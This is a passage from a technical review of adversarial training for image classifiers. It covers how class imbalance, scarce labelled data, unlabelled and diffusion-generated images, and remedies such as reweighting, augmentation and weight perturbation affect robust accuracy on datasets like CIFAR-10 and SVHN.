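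Datasets made for this problem are usually long-tailed, with class sizes that fall steadily from the most common class to the rarest. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used a ratio of 50 on CIFAR-10, which leaves 100 images in the rarest class. Adversarial training lowered overall clean accuracy from 77.2% to 62.3%, and the drop was largest for the rare classes. Robust accuracy was also lower for rare classes than for common ones.

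With the same ratio, Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, measured 29.3% robust accuracy over all classes after PGD training, but only 1.0% on the rarest class, where clean accuracy was 12.7%. A method that also perturbs the network's weights raised overall robust accuracy to 32.4% but lowered it to 0.2% on the rarest class, so an average can hide failures on rare classes. *TAET* (2025) argues that earlier work largely overlooked this problem and proposes a separate measure of balanced robustness. The problem matters because an attacker can deliberately target the rare classes, as Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming the Long Tail*.

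The gap persists in newer experiments. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports 26.3% robust accuracy over all classes and 13.2% on a broader group of rare classes. Models often misclassify attacked images of rare classes as common ones.

### How imbalance moves the boundary

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each rare class supplies 50 of 25,250 images, or 0.2% of the average loss that training minimises. Assigning an ambiguous image to a common class therefore adds little to that loss, and attacks make more images ambiguous.

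Cho and colleagues show this in a Gaussian model with r times as many images of one class as of the other. Unlike the learner in Schmidt and colleagues' model, theirs knows both class averages exactly. Let s be the distance from each average to the midpoint between them, measured in units of noise, and let a be how far the attacker can move an image towards the other class. To minimise the average error, each form of training shifts the boundary from the midpoint towards the rare class by

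$$\text{ordinary: } \frac{\ln r}{2s} \qquad\qquad \text{adversarial: } \frac{\ln r}{2(s-a)}$$

The adversarial shift is larger because the attack has brought the classes closer together. The robust error of the rare class is Φ(−(s − a) + shift), so it is always higher after adversarial training than after ordinary training. With s = 3, a = 1.5 and r = 50, the errors are:

| Training | Rare class, clean error | Rare class, robust error | Common class, robust error |
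|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial | 4.5% | 42% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, rare images count 50 times | 0.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Adversarial training still lowers the average robust error when the common class counts 50 times as much as the rare one, but it does so by giving up accuracy on part of the rare class. This effect comes from the imbalance alone. The learner already has both class averages, so the effect would be the same with a million rare images and 50 million common ones.

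Cho and colleagues found the same reversal on long-tailed CIFAR-10. Against PGD with a budget of 2/255, the ordinary network was more robust on the rare class than the adversarially trained one, although it was less robust overall. At 8/255, a reversal is hardly possible because ordinary networks have robust accuracy close to zero. In the Waterbirds experiments, adversarial training caused no such harm under pixel-bounded attacks, so imbalance seems to create a problem under these attacks that a small balanced sample does not.

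### Why reweighting helps less than expected

The usual remedy is reweighting, which multiplies the loss on images of rare classes so that they count for more. In the Gaussian model above, it moves the boundary back to the midpoint and solves the problem at a modest cost to the common class. Real networks benefit much less when the rare classes are very small. The following figures come from Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images in each common class and a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. The values for common classes follow from the overall averages:

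| Images per rare class | Training | Common, clean | Common, robust | Rare, clean | Rare, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Adversarial | 85.9% | 59.7% | 40.6% | 14.2% |
| 500 | Adversarial, reweighted | 71.8% | 40.5% | 74.8% | 42.2% |
| 50 | Adversarial | 85.6% | 59.2% | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| 50 | Adversarial, reweighted | 55.7% | 40.8% | 19.6% | 10.3% |

Reweighting lowers robust accuracy on the common classes by 18 to 19 points, whether the rare classes have 500 images each or 50. The rare classes gain 28 points with 500 images but only 9 with 50. With 500, most of the problem was apparently a misplaced boundary, which a different weight can correct. With 50, the network also has too few examples to learn the class well, and counting each image 78 times doesn't provide new ones.

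Giving a small class more weight can lower accuracy on the large class as much as it raises accuracy on the small one. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained networks on 5,000 images of cats and 50 of horses. With equal weights, the network classified every image as a cat. When each horse counted 150 times as much as a cat, robust accuracy rose from 0% to about 50% on horses and fell from 100% to about 50% on cats. The average of the two classes stayed at 50%, the same as for a classifier that ignores the image. In ordinary training, similar weights improved accuracy on horses and barely affected cats.

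Wang and colleagues' explanation is that adversarially trained networks separate the classes poorly. If a network can separate its training images completely, ordinary training eventually settles on nearly the same boundary however the classes are weighted. If the classes overlap, shifting the boundary to favour one class misclassifies more images from the other. They prove for a Gaussian model that, with a large enough imbalance, poorer separation increases both the accuracy gap between the classes before reweighting and the accuracy that the common class loses through reweighting. Their evidence from real networks is weaker because it relies on two-dimensional plots in which the features of the two classes mix. Adding a loss that pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart helped. With 50 images per rare class, their best version had 18.9% robust accuracy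 on the rare classes, compared with 16.3% for the same method without this loss.

Some reported gains also shrink or disappear under AutoAttack, a stronger test than PGD. Wu and colleagues found that reweighting raised robust accuracy from 29.3% to 34.5% under PGD, but only from 28.2% to 29.0% under AutoAttack. Rescaling the final layer's weights by class size reached 39.1% under PGD but did no better than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack. Changing the size of the class scores can cause gradient masking, because very large scores make the gradient vanish and very small ones make the attack push every image of a class in the same direction. Wang and colleagues' reweighting results rely on PGD, so they may be too high.

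Balanced softmax, a more successful correction, builds the class sizes n_i into the loss:

$$-\log \frac{n_y\, e^{z_y}}{\sum_i n_i\, e^{z_i}}$$

Here z_i is the network's score for class i. During training, a rare class needs a higher score to reach the same probability as a common one. At test time, the calculation no longer includes class sizes, and the rare class keeps its higher score. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, this raised clean accuracy by 12 points, from 62.3% to 74.5%, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack by only 2.4 points. Most of the additional images the network recognised were still easy to attack.

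Corrections like this may also make robust overfitting worse for rare classes. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, a network trained with balanced softmax had 22.0% robust accuracy on the rarest CIFAR-10 class at its best checkpoint and 8.7% at the end of training. Its robust accuracy over all classes fell from 35.9% to 29.4%. The larger drop for the rarest class is some evidence that overfitting gets worse with fewer images, although it comes from a single class of 100 images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (Yue, Mou and colleagues, 2024) also reports robust overfitting on unbalanced data.

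Other methods change the attack as well as the loss. Zhang and colleagues use larger perturbation budgets for rare classes during training, which pushes the decision boundary away from them. When Zhao and colleagues tested this, robust accuracy on the rare classes rose from 13.2% to 18.6%. Their own method combines such budgets with a corrected loss and an extra penalty on the pairs of classes that the model most often confuses under attack. It reached 27.9% on the rare classes, compared with 35.3% over all classes.

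### Scarce perturbations or scarce images?

To separate imbalance from scarcity, one can remove the imbalance without adding any photographs. Cho and colleagues did this with a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, in which the ten rarest classes have about 50 to 60 images each and the most common has 500. They repeated images of rare classes and dropped images of common ones until every class had the same number. Here "rare" means the ten rarest classes, and the attack is PGD-20 at 8/255:

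| Training | All, clean | All, robust | Rare, clean | Rare, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the unbalanced set | 42.7% | 17.3% | 20.4% | 7.7% |
| Balanced softmax on the unbalanced set | 45.4% | 18.0% | 33.1% | 12.4% |
| PGD on the balanced set | 35.7% | 14.9% | 34.6% | 14.1% |
| Self-distillation, using both sets | 46.1% | 22.4% | 38.9% | 17.9% |

Dropping images of common classes and repeating those of rare ones nearly doubled robust accuracy on the rare classes, although it added no new information about them. Imbalance therefore caused much of the rare classes' failure on the unbalanced set.

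Cho and colleagues propose self-distillation, which trains a second network on the full unbalanced set with balanced softmax while also training it to imitate the network trained on the balanced set. This method also did best on the rare classes. Images of common classes therefore seem to help the rare classes once the common ones no longer dominate training, although imitation and longer training may account for part of the gain.

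Together with the results of Losch and colleagues, this suggests that a class needs enough images of its own more than it needs perturbed ones. Their networks trained on perturbed images of cats and 5,000 clean images of each of the other nine classes, and reached about half of the usual robustness on those nine. The rare classes in Wang and colleagues' experiment had perturbed images at every step, but only 50 originals each, and ended with 1.6% robust accuracy. The attacks differ in strength, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But clean accuracy in the rare classes was only 9%, and robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so protection from other classes could not have made it high.

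This also fits the few-shot results, in which features learned by adversarial training on base classes carried over to novel classes, and the ImageNet tests, in which perturbed examples from 10 of 1,000 classes preserved much of the resistance to an attack. Perturbed examples of a class still matter when the class is hard to recognise. When a network trained on 5,000 clean pictures of cats and perturbed versions of every car picture, it withstood attacks on only 3% of cat pictures, compared with 41% when it trained on perturbed images of every class.

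## What makes up for missing examples, and what does that show about the cause?

If adversarial training fails because a small sample contains too little information, adding images should help, and it should raise robust accuracy more than clean accuracy because ordinary classification needs fewer images. If the training procedure is at fault, a better procedure should help without new images. At the smallest sample sizes tested, new photographs help most, even unlabelled ones. On full datasets, however, artificial images made from the original photographs can help as much as new photographs.

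### Learning from unlabelled images

Part of learning to resist attacks doesn't require labels, because the network only has to keep its prediction the same under attack, whatever the image shows. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, separate errors on clean images from predictions that change under attack, and argue that the changing predictions are the larger problem. They cite the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which loses nearly half of its correct answers under attack.

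Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, developed much the same method independently. They call it robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, without any attack.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images. Some of these pseudo-labels will be wrong.
3. Train a new network adversarially on all the images, treating the pseudo-labels as correct.

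The first step can succeed with too few labelled images for robust training, because ordinary classification needs fewer.

In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, this closes the gap between the two tasks almost completely. Let ŷ be the pseudo-labels of m unlabelled images, whose true labels y are unknown to the learner. The weights are then

$$w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat y_i x_i = \Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat y_i y_i\Big)\theta + \frac{\sigma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat y_i g_i$$

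The bracket equals the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. As long as this difference is clearly positive, the first term points in the right direction, and the noise in the second term averages out as the number of images grows.

In the earlier worked example, with 10,000 pixels, a single labelled image produced a classifier with an ordinary error of about 0.004% and a robust error of nearly 100%. That classifier would almost certainly label nine more images correctly. Averaging those nine would give a robust error of about 1%, the same as if a person had labelled them. If a third of the labels were wrong at random, the bracket would shrink to one third, and the learner would need about nine times as many images.

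Uesato and colleagues prove that one labelled image and on the order of ε²√d unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. This is the same rate as with labelled images, up to a constant factor. Carmon and colleagues prove a similar result for noisier data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) also concludes that unlabelled data can make robust generalisation in a Gaussian model almost as easy as ordinary generalisation. Training still needs many images, but few of them need labels.

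### Tests on full datasets

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10. The images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was selected. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose to 62.5%, from 55.4% for TRADES, the best earlier method in their comparison that used no additional images. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. When they used the same images in ordinary training, clean accuracy rose only from 96.0% to 96.4%, and the network had no robustness.

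The images therefore helped robust training far more than ordinary training, as the lack-of-data explanation predicts. But the adversarially trained network also became better at recognising clean images, which explains part of its gain under attack.

The house numbers in SVHN allow a cleaner test, because the dataset has a large set of extra images whose labels researchers can either use or ignore. With a budget of 4/255, the results were:

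| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| The same 604,000, all labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Almost all of the gain comes from the images, and the labels add only 0.4 points. The attack also overturns fewer of the network's correct answers, about 20% in the first row and 11% in the other two.

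Whether extra labels help adversarial training more than ordinary training depends on how one measures the gain. With all the extra labels, ordinary training on SVHN improved from 96.6% to 98.2% clean accuracy, a gain of 1.6 points, while adversarial training gained 11 points of robust accuracy. But the ordinary network started with few errors left to remove, and in proportion both error rates fell by nearly half.

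Additional images could also help simply by preventing robust overfitting, the decline in robust accuracy late in training. Carmon and colleagues saw this decline only when they trained without unlabelled images. But when they trained on the labelled images alone and stopped at the best point, robust accuracy was 54.1%, 8 points below the result with unlabelled images.

They also tried stability training, which uses random noise instead of an attack, and saw no overfitting. They combined it with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, to get a statistical guarantee that no small perturbation can change the answer. Adding unlabelled images raised guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. Unlabelled images therefore help even when there is no robust overfitting to prevent, and the gain doesn't depend on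 the strength of a particular attack.

The content of the photographs matters too. When Carmon and colleagues replaced the selected photographs with random ones from the web collection, which rarely show any of the ten classes, adversarial training gained almost nothing. When about 80% of the photographs were relevant, it did nearly as well as with the full selection.

### Few labels or few photographs?

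Uesato and colleagues tested much smaller labelled sets. They kept 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, or about 400 per class, and 1,000 from SVHN, about 100 per class. They then added 32,000 and 60,000 images from the same datasets, with or without labels. The attack had 20 steps, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 of the brightness range on SVHN:

| Dataset | Robust accuracy, labelled images only | With added unlabelled images | With the same images labelled |
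|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

Unlabelled images improve accuracy about 94% as much as labelled ones do on CIFAR-10, and about 91% as much on SVHN. Uesato and colleagues report 97.6% and 97.9%, but they appear to have divided one final accuracy by the other without first subtracting the starting accuracy from each.

The method combines pseudo-labels with a penalty on predictions that change under attack. Even without pseudo-labels, the penalty raised robust accuracy by about 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on SVHN.

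The 20-step attack may exaggerate these gains. In a later experiment with the full CIFAR-10 and 200,000 web images, the same method beat TRADES on a network of the same size by 5.1 points under this attack, but by only 0.8 under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. A stronger attack would probably also reduce the 22-point gain with 4,000 labels, though it seems unlikely to remove all of it.

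Uesato and colleagues also tested how accurate the pseudo-labels must be. They trained several ordinary classifiers, the weakest on 500 images, and used each to label 16,000 new images for adversarial training. The classifiers mislabelled between 7% and 48% of the images. Robust accuracy barely changed as label error rose from 7% to 23%, and even at 48% it was 6.3 points higher than with the best method that used no unlabelled images. But when they trained ordinary networks on such labels, clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points for each additional point of label error.

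A network can therefore learn much of its resistance from photographs that it cannot classify correctly. But this test does not show what happens with only 50 labels per class, because its final training stage also included 4,000 correctly labelled images.

Carmon and colleagues reduced the number of labels further but kept all the photographs. With 8,000 labels, robust accuracy was higher than for the best network trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images. With 2,000 labels, or about 200 per class, it was only 2 points lower. The remaining labels still contributed indirectly, because the program that selected the 500,000 web images was trained on all 50,000. Carmon and colleagues expect that training this program on fewer labels would have made little difference.

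*Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) reports that the performance of self-training often drops significantly with less than about 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels. Methods that first learn robust features from images without labels do better, reaching over 85% of the robustness of fully supervised training with 1% to 10% of the labels (50 to 500 per class). Better pseudo-labels also help. Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*, first train a teacher network on labelled and unlabelled images together. With 8% of the CIFAR-10 labels, their method comes close to the clean and robust accuracy of supervised adversarial training with all of them.

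All these experiments used few labels but many photographs. A network given 50 labelled pictures of frogs and 4,950 unlabelled ones still trains on 5,000 pictures of frogs. The results are good evidence that adversarial training needs many photographs more than it needs many labels. They don't help a doctor who has only 50 scans of a rare disease and cannot get more.

Unlabelled images from outside the dataset also help, but less than images from the dataset itself. When Uesato and colleagues drew the 32,000 unlabelled images from the web collection instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with 4,000 labels was 48.6%, about 5.5 points lower than with CIFAR-10 images but 16 points higher than with no unlabelled images. In their experiments with the full CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 web images worked less well than adding 200,000, which they attribute to the larger set containing more unrelated pictures.

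Adding many images also changed the cause of failure from too little data to too small a network. With several hundred thousand images, the networks had low robust accuracy even on their own training images. With 200,000 web images, deeper networks raised robust accuracy under MultiTargeted from 53.4% to 56.3%.

### Generated images

A generative model, or generator, learns to produce new images that resemble its training images. The most useful generators for this purpose are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. A diffusion model creates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps.

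Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained a generator and an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They drew a million new images from the generator, labelled them with the classifier, and trained a robust network on the real and generated images. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 54.4% to 60.7%. A larger network trained on 100 million generated images reached 66.1%, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier model without additional data. That earlier model had reached 65.9% when trained with additional real images.

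So images made from the original 50,000 photographs helped about as much as a large number of new photographs. This weakens the evidence from unlabelled images on full datasets, because the improvement from new photographs doesn't prove that the originals contained too little information.

A generated image of a frog contains no information about frogs beyond what comes from the training photographs and the assumptions built into the generator. In the Gaussian model, generated images would not help. A generator fitted to n images would center each class on its sample mean, and averaging a million images drawn from it would give the same mean again. The gain on CIFAR-10 therefore suggests that adversarial training had not used all the information in the 50,000 photographs, or that the generator's design added useful assumptions about images in general.

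Robust accuracy depends heavily on which generator produces the training images. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) compares networks trained on a million generated images each, with no real ones. Training on images from a diffusion model gave 53.1% robust accuracy on real test images, compared with 48.7% from training on the 50,000 real photographs. Images from six generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator, gave 32.4% to 45.0%.

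Ordinary measures of image quality did not predict this result. StyleGAN, one of the older generators, scored slightly better than the diffusion model on a standard measure but gave 8 points less robust accuracy. A better predictor was whether a classifier could learn to tell generated images from real ones while an attacker perturbed both. Even very small perturbations made this almost impossible for the diffusion model's images.

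Gowal and colleagues argue that extra images must be both realistic and different from the training images. For 10,000 images from each source of extra images, they found the most similar image among the training images, the test images and other images from the same source. The closest match was a training image for 90% of the images made by mixup, which blends pairs of training images. For images from the diffusion model, it was a training image 29% of the time and a test image another 29%, so the model was not simply copying its training set.

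Even very unrealistic images helped slightly. Adding blurry pictures drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class's 5,000 training images raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points.

Better diffusion models raised robust accuracy further with the same training images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) report 70.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100 without external datasets, 4.6 and 8.0 points above the previous best results. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, but a generator for it is trained on all 50,000 images.

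Some generated images come from models trained on photographs outside the classifier's training set. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 classes from ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues used a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet. Robust accuracy rose by 5.1 points and clean accuracy by 9.4. Part of this gain may come from the extra photographs, much as pretrained image-text models add knowledge from other data.

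### A generator with only a few images

None of these experiments trains a generator on a few dozen images per class, and such a generator would probably reproduce its training images. According to *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025), a perfect solution to the usual training objective for diffusion models only replicates the training images. Real models avoid this when they have enough data, but with small datasets, ordinary training makes the generated images resemble individual training images. The paper's datasets include one of 300 photographs of faces.

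Other work supports this. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023) concludes that diffusion models trained on few brain scans or chest X-rays are likely to memorise them. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that, with enough images, two models trained on separate subsets learn nearly the same distribution and produce new pictures.

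A generator trained on 50 images per class might therefore return near-copies of those 50, which would add little to what adversarial training already does with them. The pseudo-labels would also be a problem. On CIFAR-10, the classifier that Uesato and colleagues trained on 500 images mislabelled about half of the new images. Gowal and colleagues found that a moderately weak classifier was still useful. Generated images gave 58.2% robust accuracy when the classifier that labelled them was 74% accurate, compared with 60.7% when it was 96% accurate. But the generator in that test had learned from the full dataset.

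The best available small-sample evidence comes from *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, which uses 128, 256 or 512 labelled images per class. For every labelled image, it adds one unlabelled example, either a real photograph or an artificial example made with Gaussian noise. Robust accuracy under FGSM and PGD was only slightly lower with the artificial examples than with the photographs. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from smoothing the classifier rather than from new information. However, adding only one photograph per labelled image left little room for real photographs to outperform artificial examples.

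A more decisive experiment would train a generator on only the 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images that Uesato and colleagues used, then compare its output with the 32,000 real unlabelled images, which raised robust accuracy by 22 points. If the generated images recovered most of that gain, the original failure would lie mainly in how adversarial training uses its images. If they recovered little, missing information would be the better explanation. The generator could use the training method that *Does Generation Require Memorization?* proposes, which reduces copying on small datasets.

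### Beyond more images

Recent work also uses the internal features of generators, not just the images they produce. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) classifies images using the features of a diffusion model trained without labels. These features provide some robustness without adversarial training, but clean and robust accuracy are both lower than in the best adversarially trained networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) instead trains a classifier adversarially while aligning its features with those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent improvements across datasets. Both results fit the idea that a generator learns useful structure that adversarial training alone misses.

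Much of the additional data also seems redundant. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) selects or generates images near the boundary between classes, mixed with some further away. This gives nearly the same robust accuracy with 5 to 10 times fewer unlabelled images. Carmon and colleagues had already found that 100,000 unlabelled images provided about half the benefit of 500,000, although they did not tune the training separately for each amount.

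Researchers also try to describe such trends with scaling laws, formulas for how performance changes as models, data or computing time grow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) applies this approach to adversarial robustness and adds an evaluation with human participants. A law fitted to large training runs poorly predicts results with a few dozen images per class, where a generator may copy its training images and pseudo-labels become unreliable.

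*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) estimates, by fitting a formula to existing models, that the attacks' success rate falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. That rate is an average over random perturbations, geometric masks and other image alterations, and doesn't include gradient attacks such as PGD. The paper also compares finished models, so its results don't show whether a larger network would help when there are few training images.

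Network size affects how much a classifier benefits from generated data. In experiments by Gowal and colleagues with 100 million generated images, a small network reached 58.5% robust accuracy, while the largest reached 66.1%. On ImageNet, generated images gave a medium-sized network almost no improvement. Making up for a shortage of images with generated ones may therefore also require a larger network.

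### Remedies that add no images

Data augmentation can hide a random patch of each training image (Cutout) or replace a patch with part of another image (CutMix). Such augmentation improves ordinary training considerably, but early attempts to combine it with adversarial training were disappointing. In tests by Carmon and colleagues, Cutout raised robust accuracy from 47.5% to 51.2%, still below the 54.1% they got by stopping training early. AutoAugment, which uses a learned set of alterations, did not help.

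*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) finds that augmentation helps when combined with weight averaging. The combination raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.9 points over a previous best of 57.2%, without external data.

The explanation again involves robust overfitting, because averaging weights over many training steps helps only if the weights at those steps are still good. An earlier version of the same work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), notes that augmentation alone slows the decline in robust accuracy without raising its peak. When CutMix was combined with weight averaging, robust accuracy kept rising throughout training and ended well above the best result from the other augmentations.

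Weight perturbation changes the training problem itself. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) applies an attack to the network's weights as well as to the images:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+v,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

Here v is a small change to the weights, limited in proportion to their size. Training then favours weights that still work after such a change, which makes it harder to fit the training images with weights that work only at precise values.

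Gowal and colleagues list a robust accuracy of 56.2% for this method on CIFAR-10. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* reports 53.1% for TRADES with a network of the same type and size, so the gain is about 3 points, with clean accuracy nearly unchanged. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) finds that the gain comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting. Small weight perturbations also somewhat raise the best robust accuracy reached during training, but large ones lower it.

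These methods improve robustness with the same photographs, which shows that some of the failure lies in training. They gain about 3 points, compared with 22 points from adding unlabelled photographs at 400 labels per class, although the baselines are very different. Weight perturbation may also do little for a class with few images. When Cho and colleagues tested a method of this kind on unbalanced data, it raised average robust accuracy but lowered robust accuracy on the rarest class.

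Few of these remedies have results on small datasets. The table gives the gain in robust accuracy at the smallest number of images or labels per class for which a comparable figure is available:

| Remedy | What it adds | Gain at the smallest size | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training on unlabelled images | New photographs | 18 points with 100 labels per class (SVHN); 22 points with 400 (CIFAR-10) | Too few photographs, more than too few labels |
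| Robust features learned without labels | New photographs | Over 85% of fully supervised robustness with 50 to 500 labels per class (CIFAR-10) | Too few photographs, more than too few labels |
| Artificial examples made with Gaussian noise | No new photographs | Nearly as much as the same number of real photographs, with 128 to 512 labels per class (CIFAR-10) | A classifier that is not smooth enough |
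| Images from a diffusion model trained on the same dataset | The generator's assumptions about images | 3 to 8 points over earlier best results with 500 images per class (CIFAR-100) | Training that leaves information unused |
| Augmentation with weight averaging | Altered copies of the training images | 3 points with 5,000 images per class (CIFAR-10) | Robust overfitting |
| Weight perturbation | A constraint on the weights | About 3 points with 5,000 images per class (CIFAR-10); none for a rare class with 100 | Robust overfitting |
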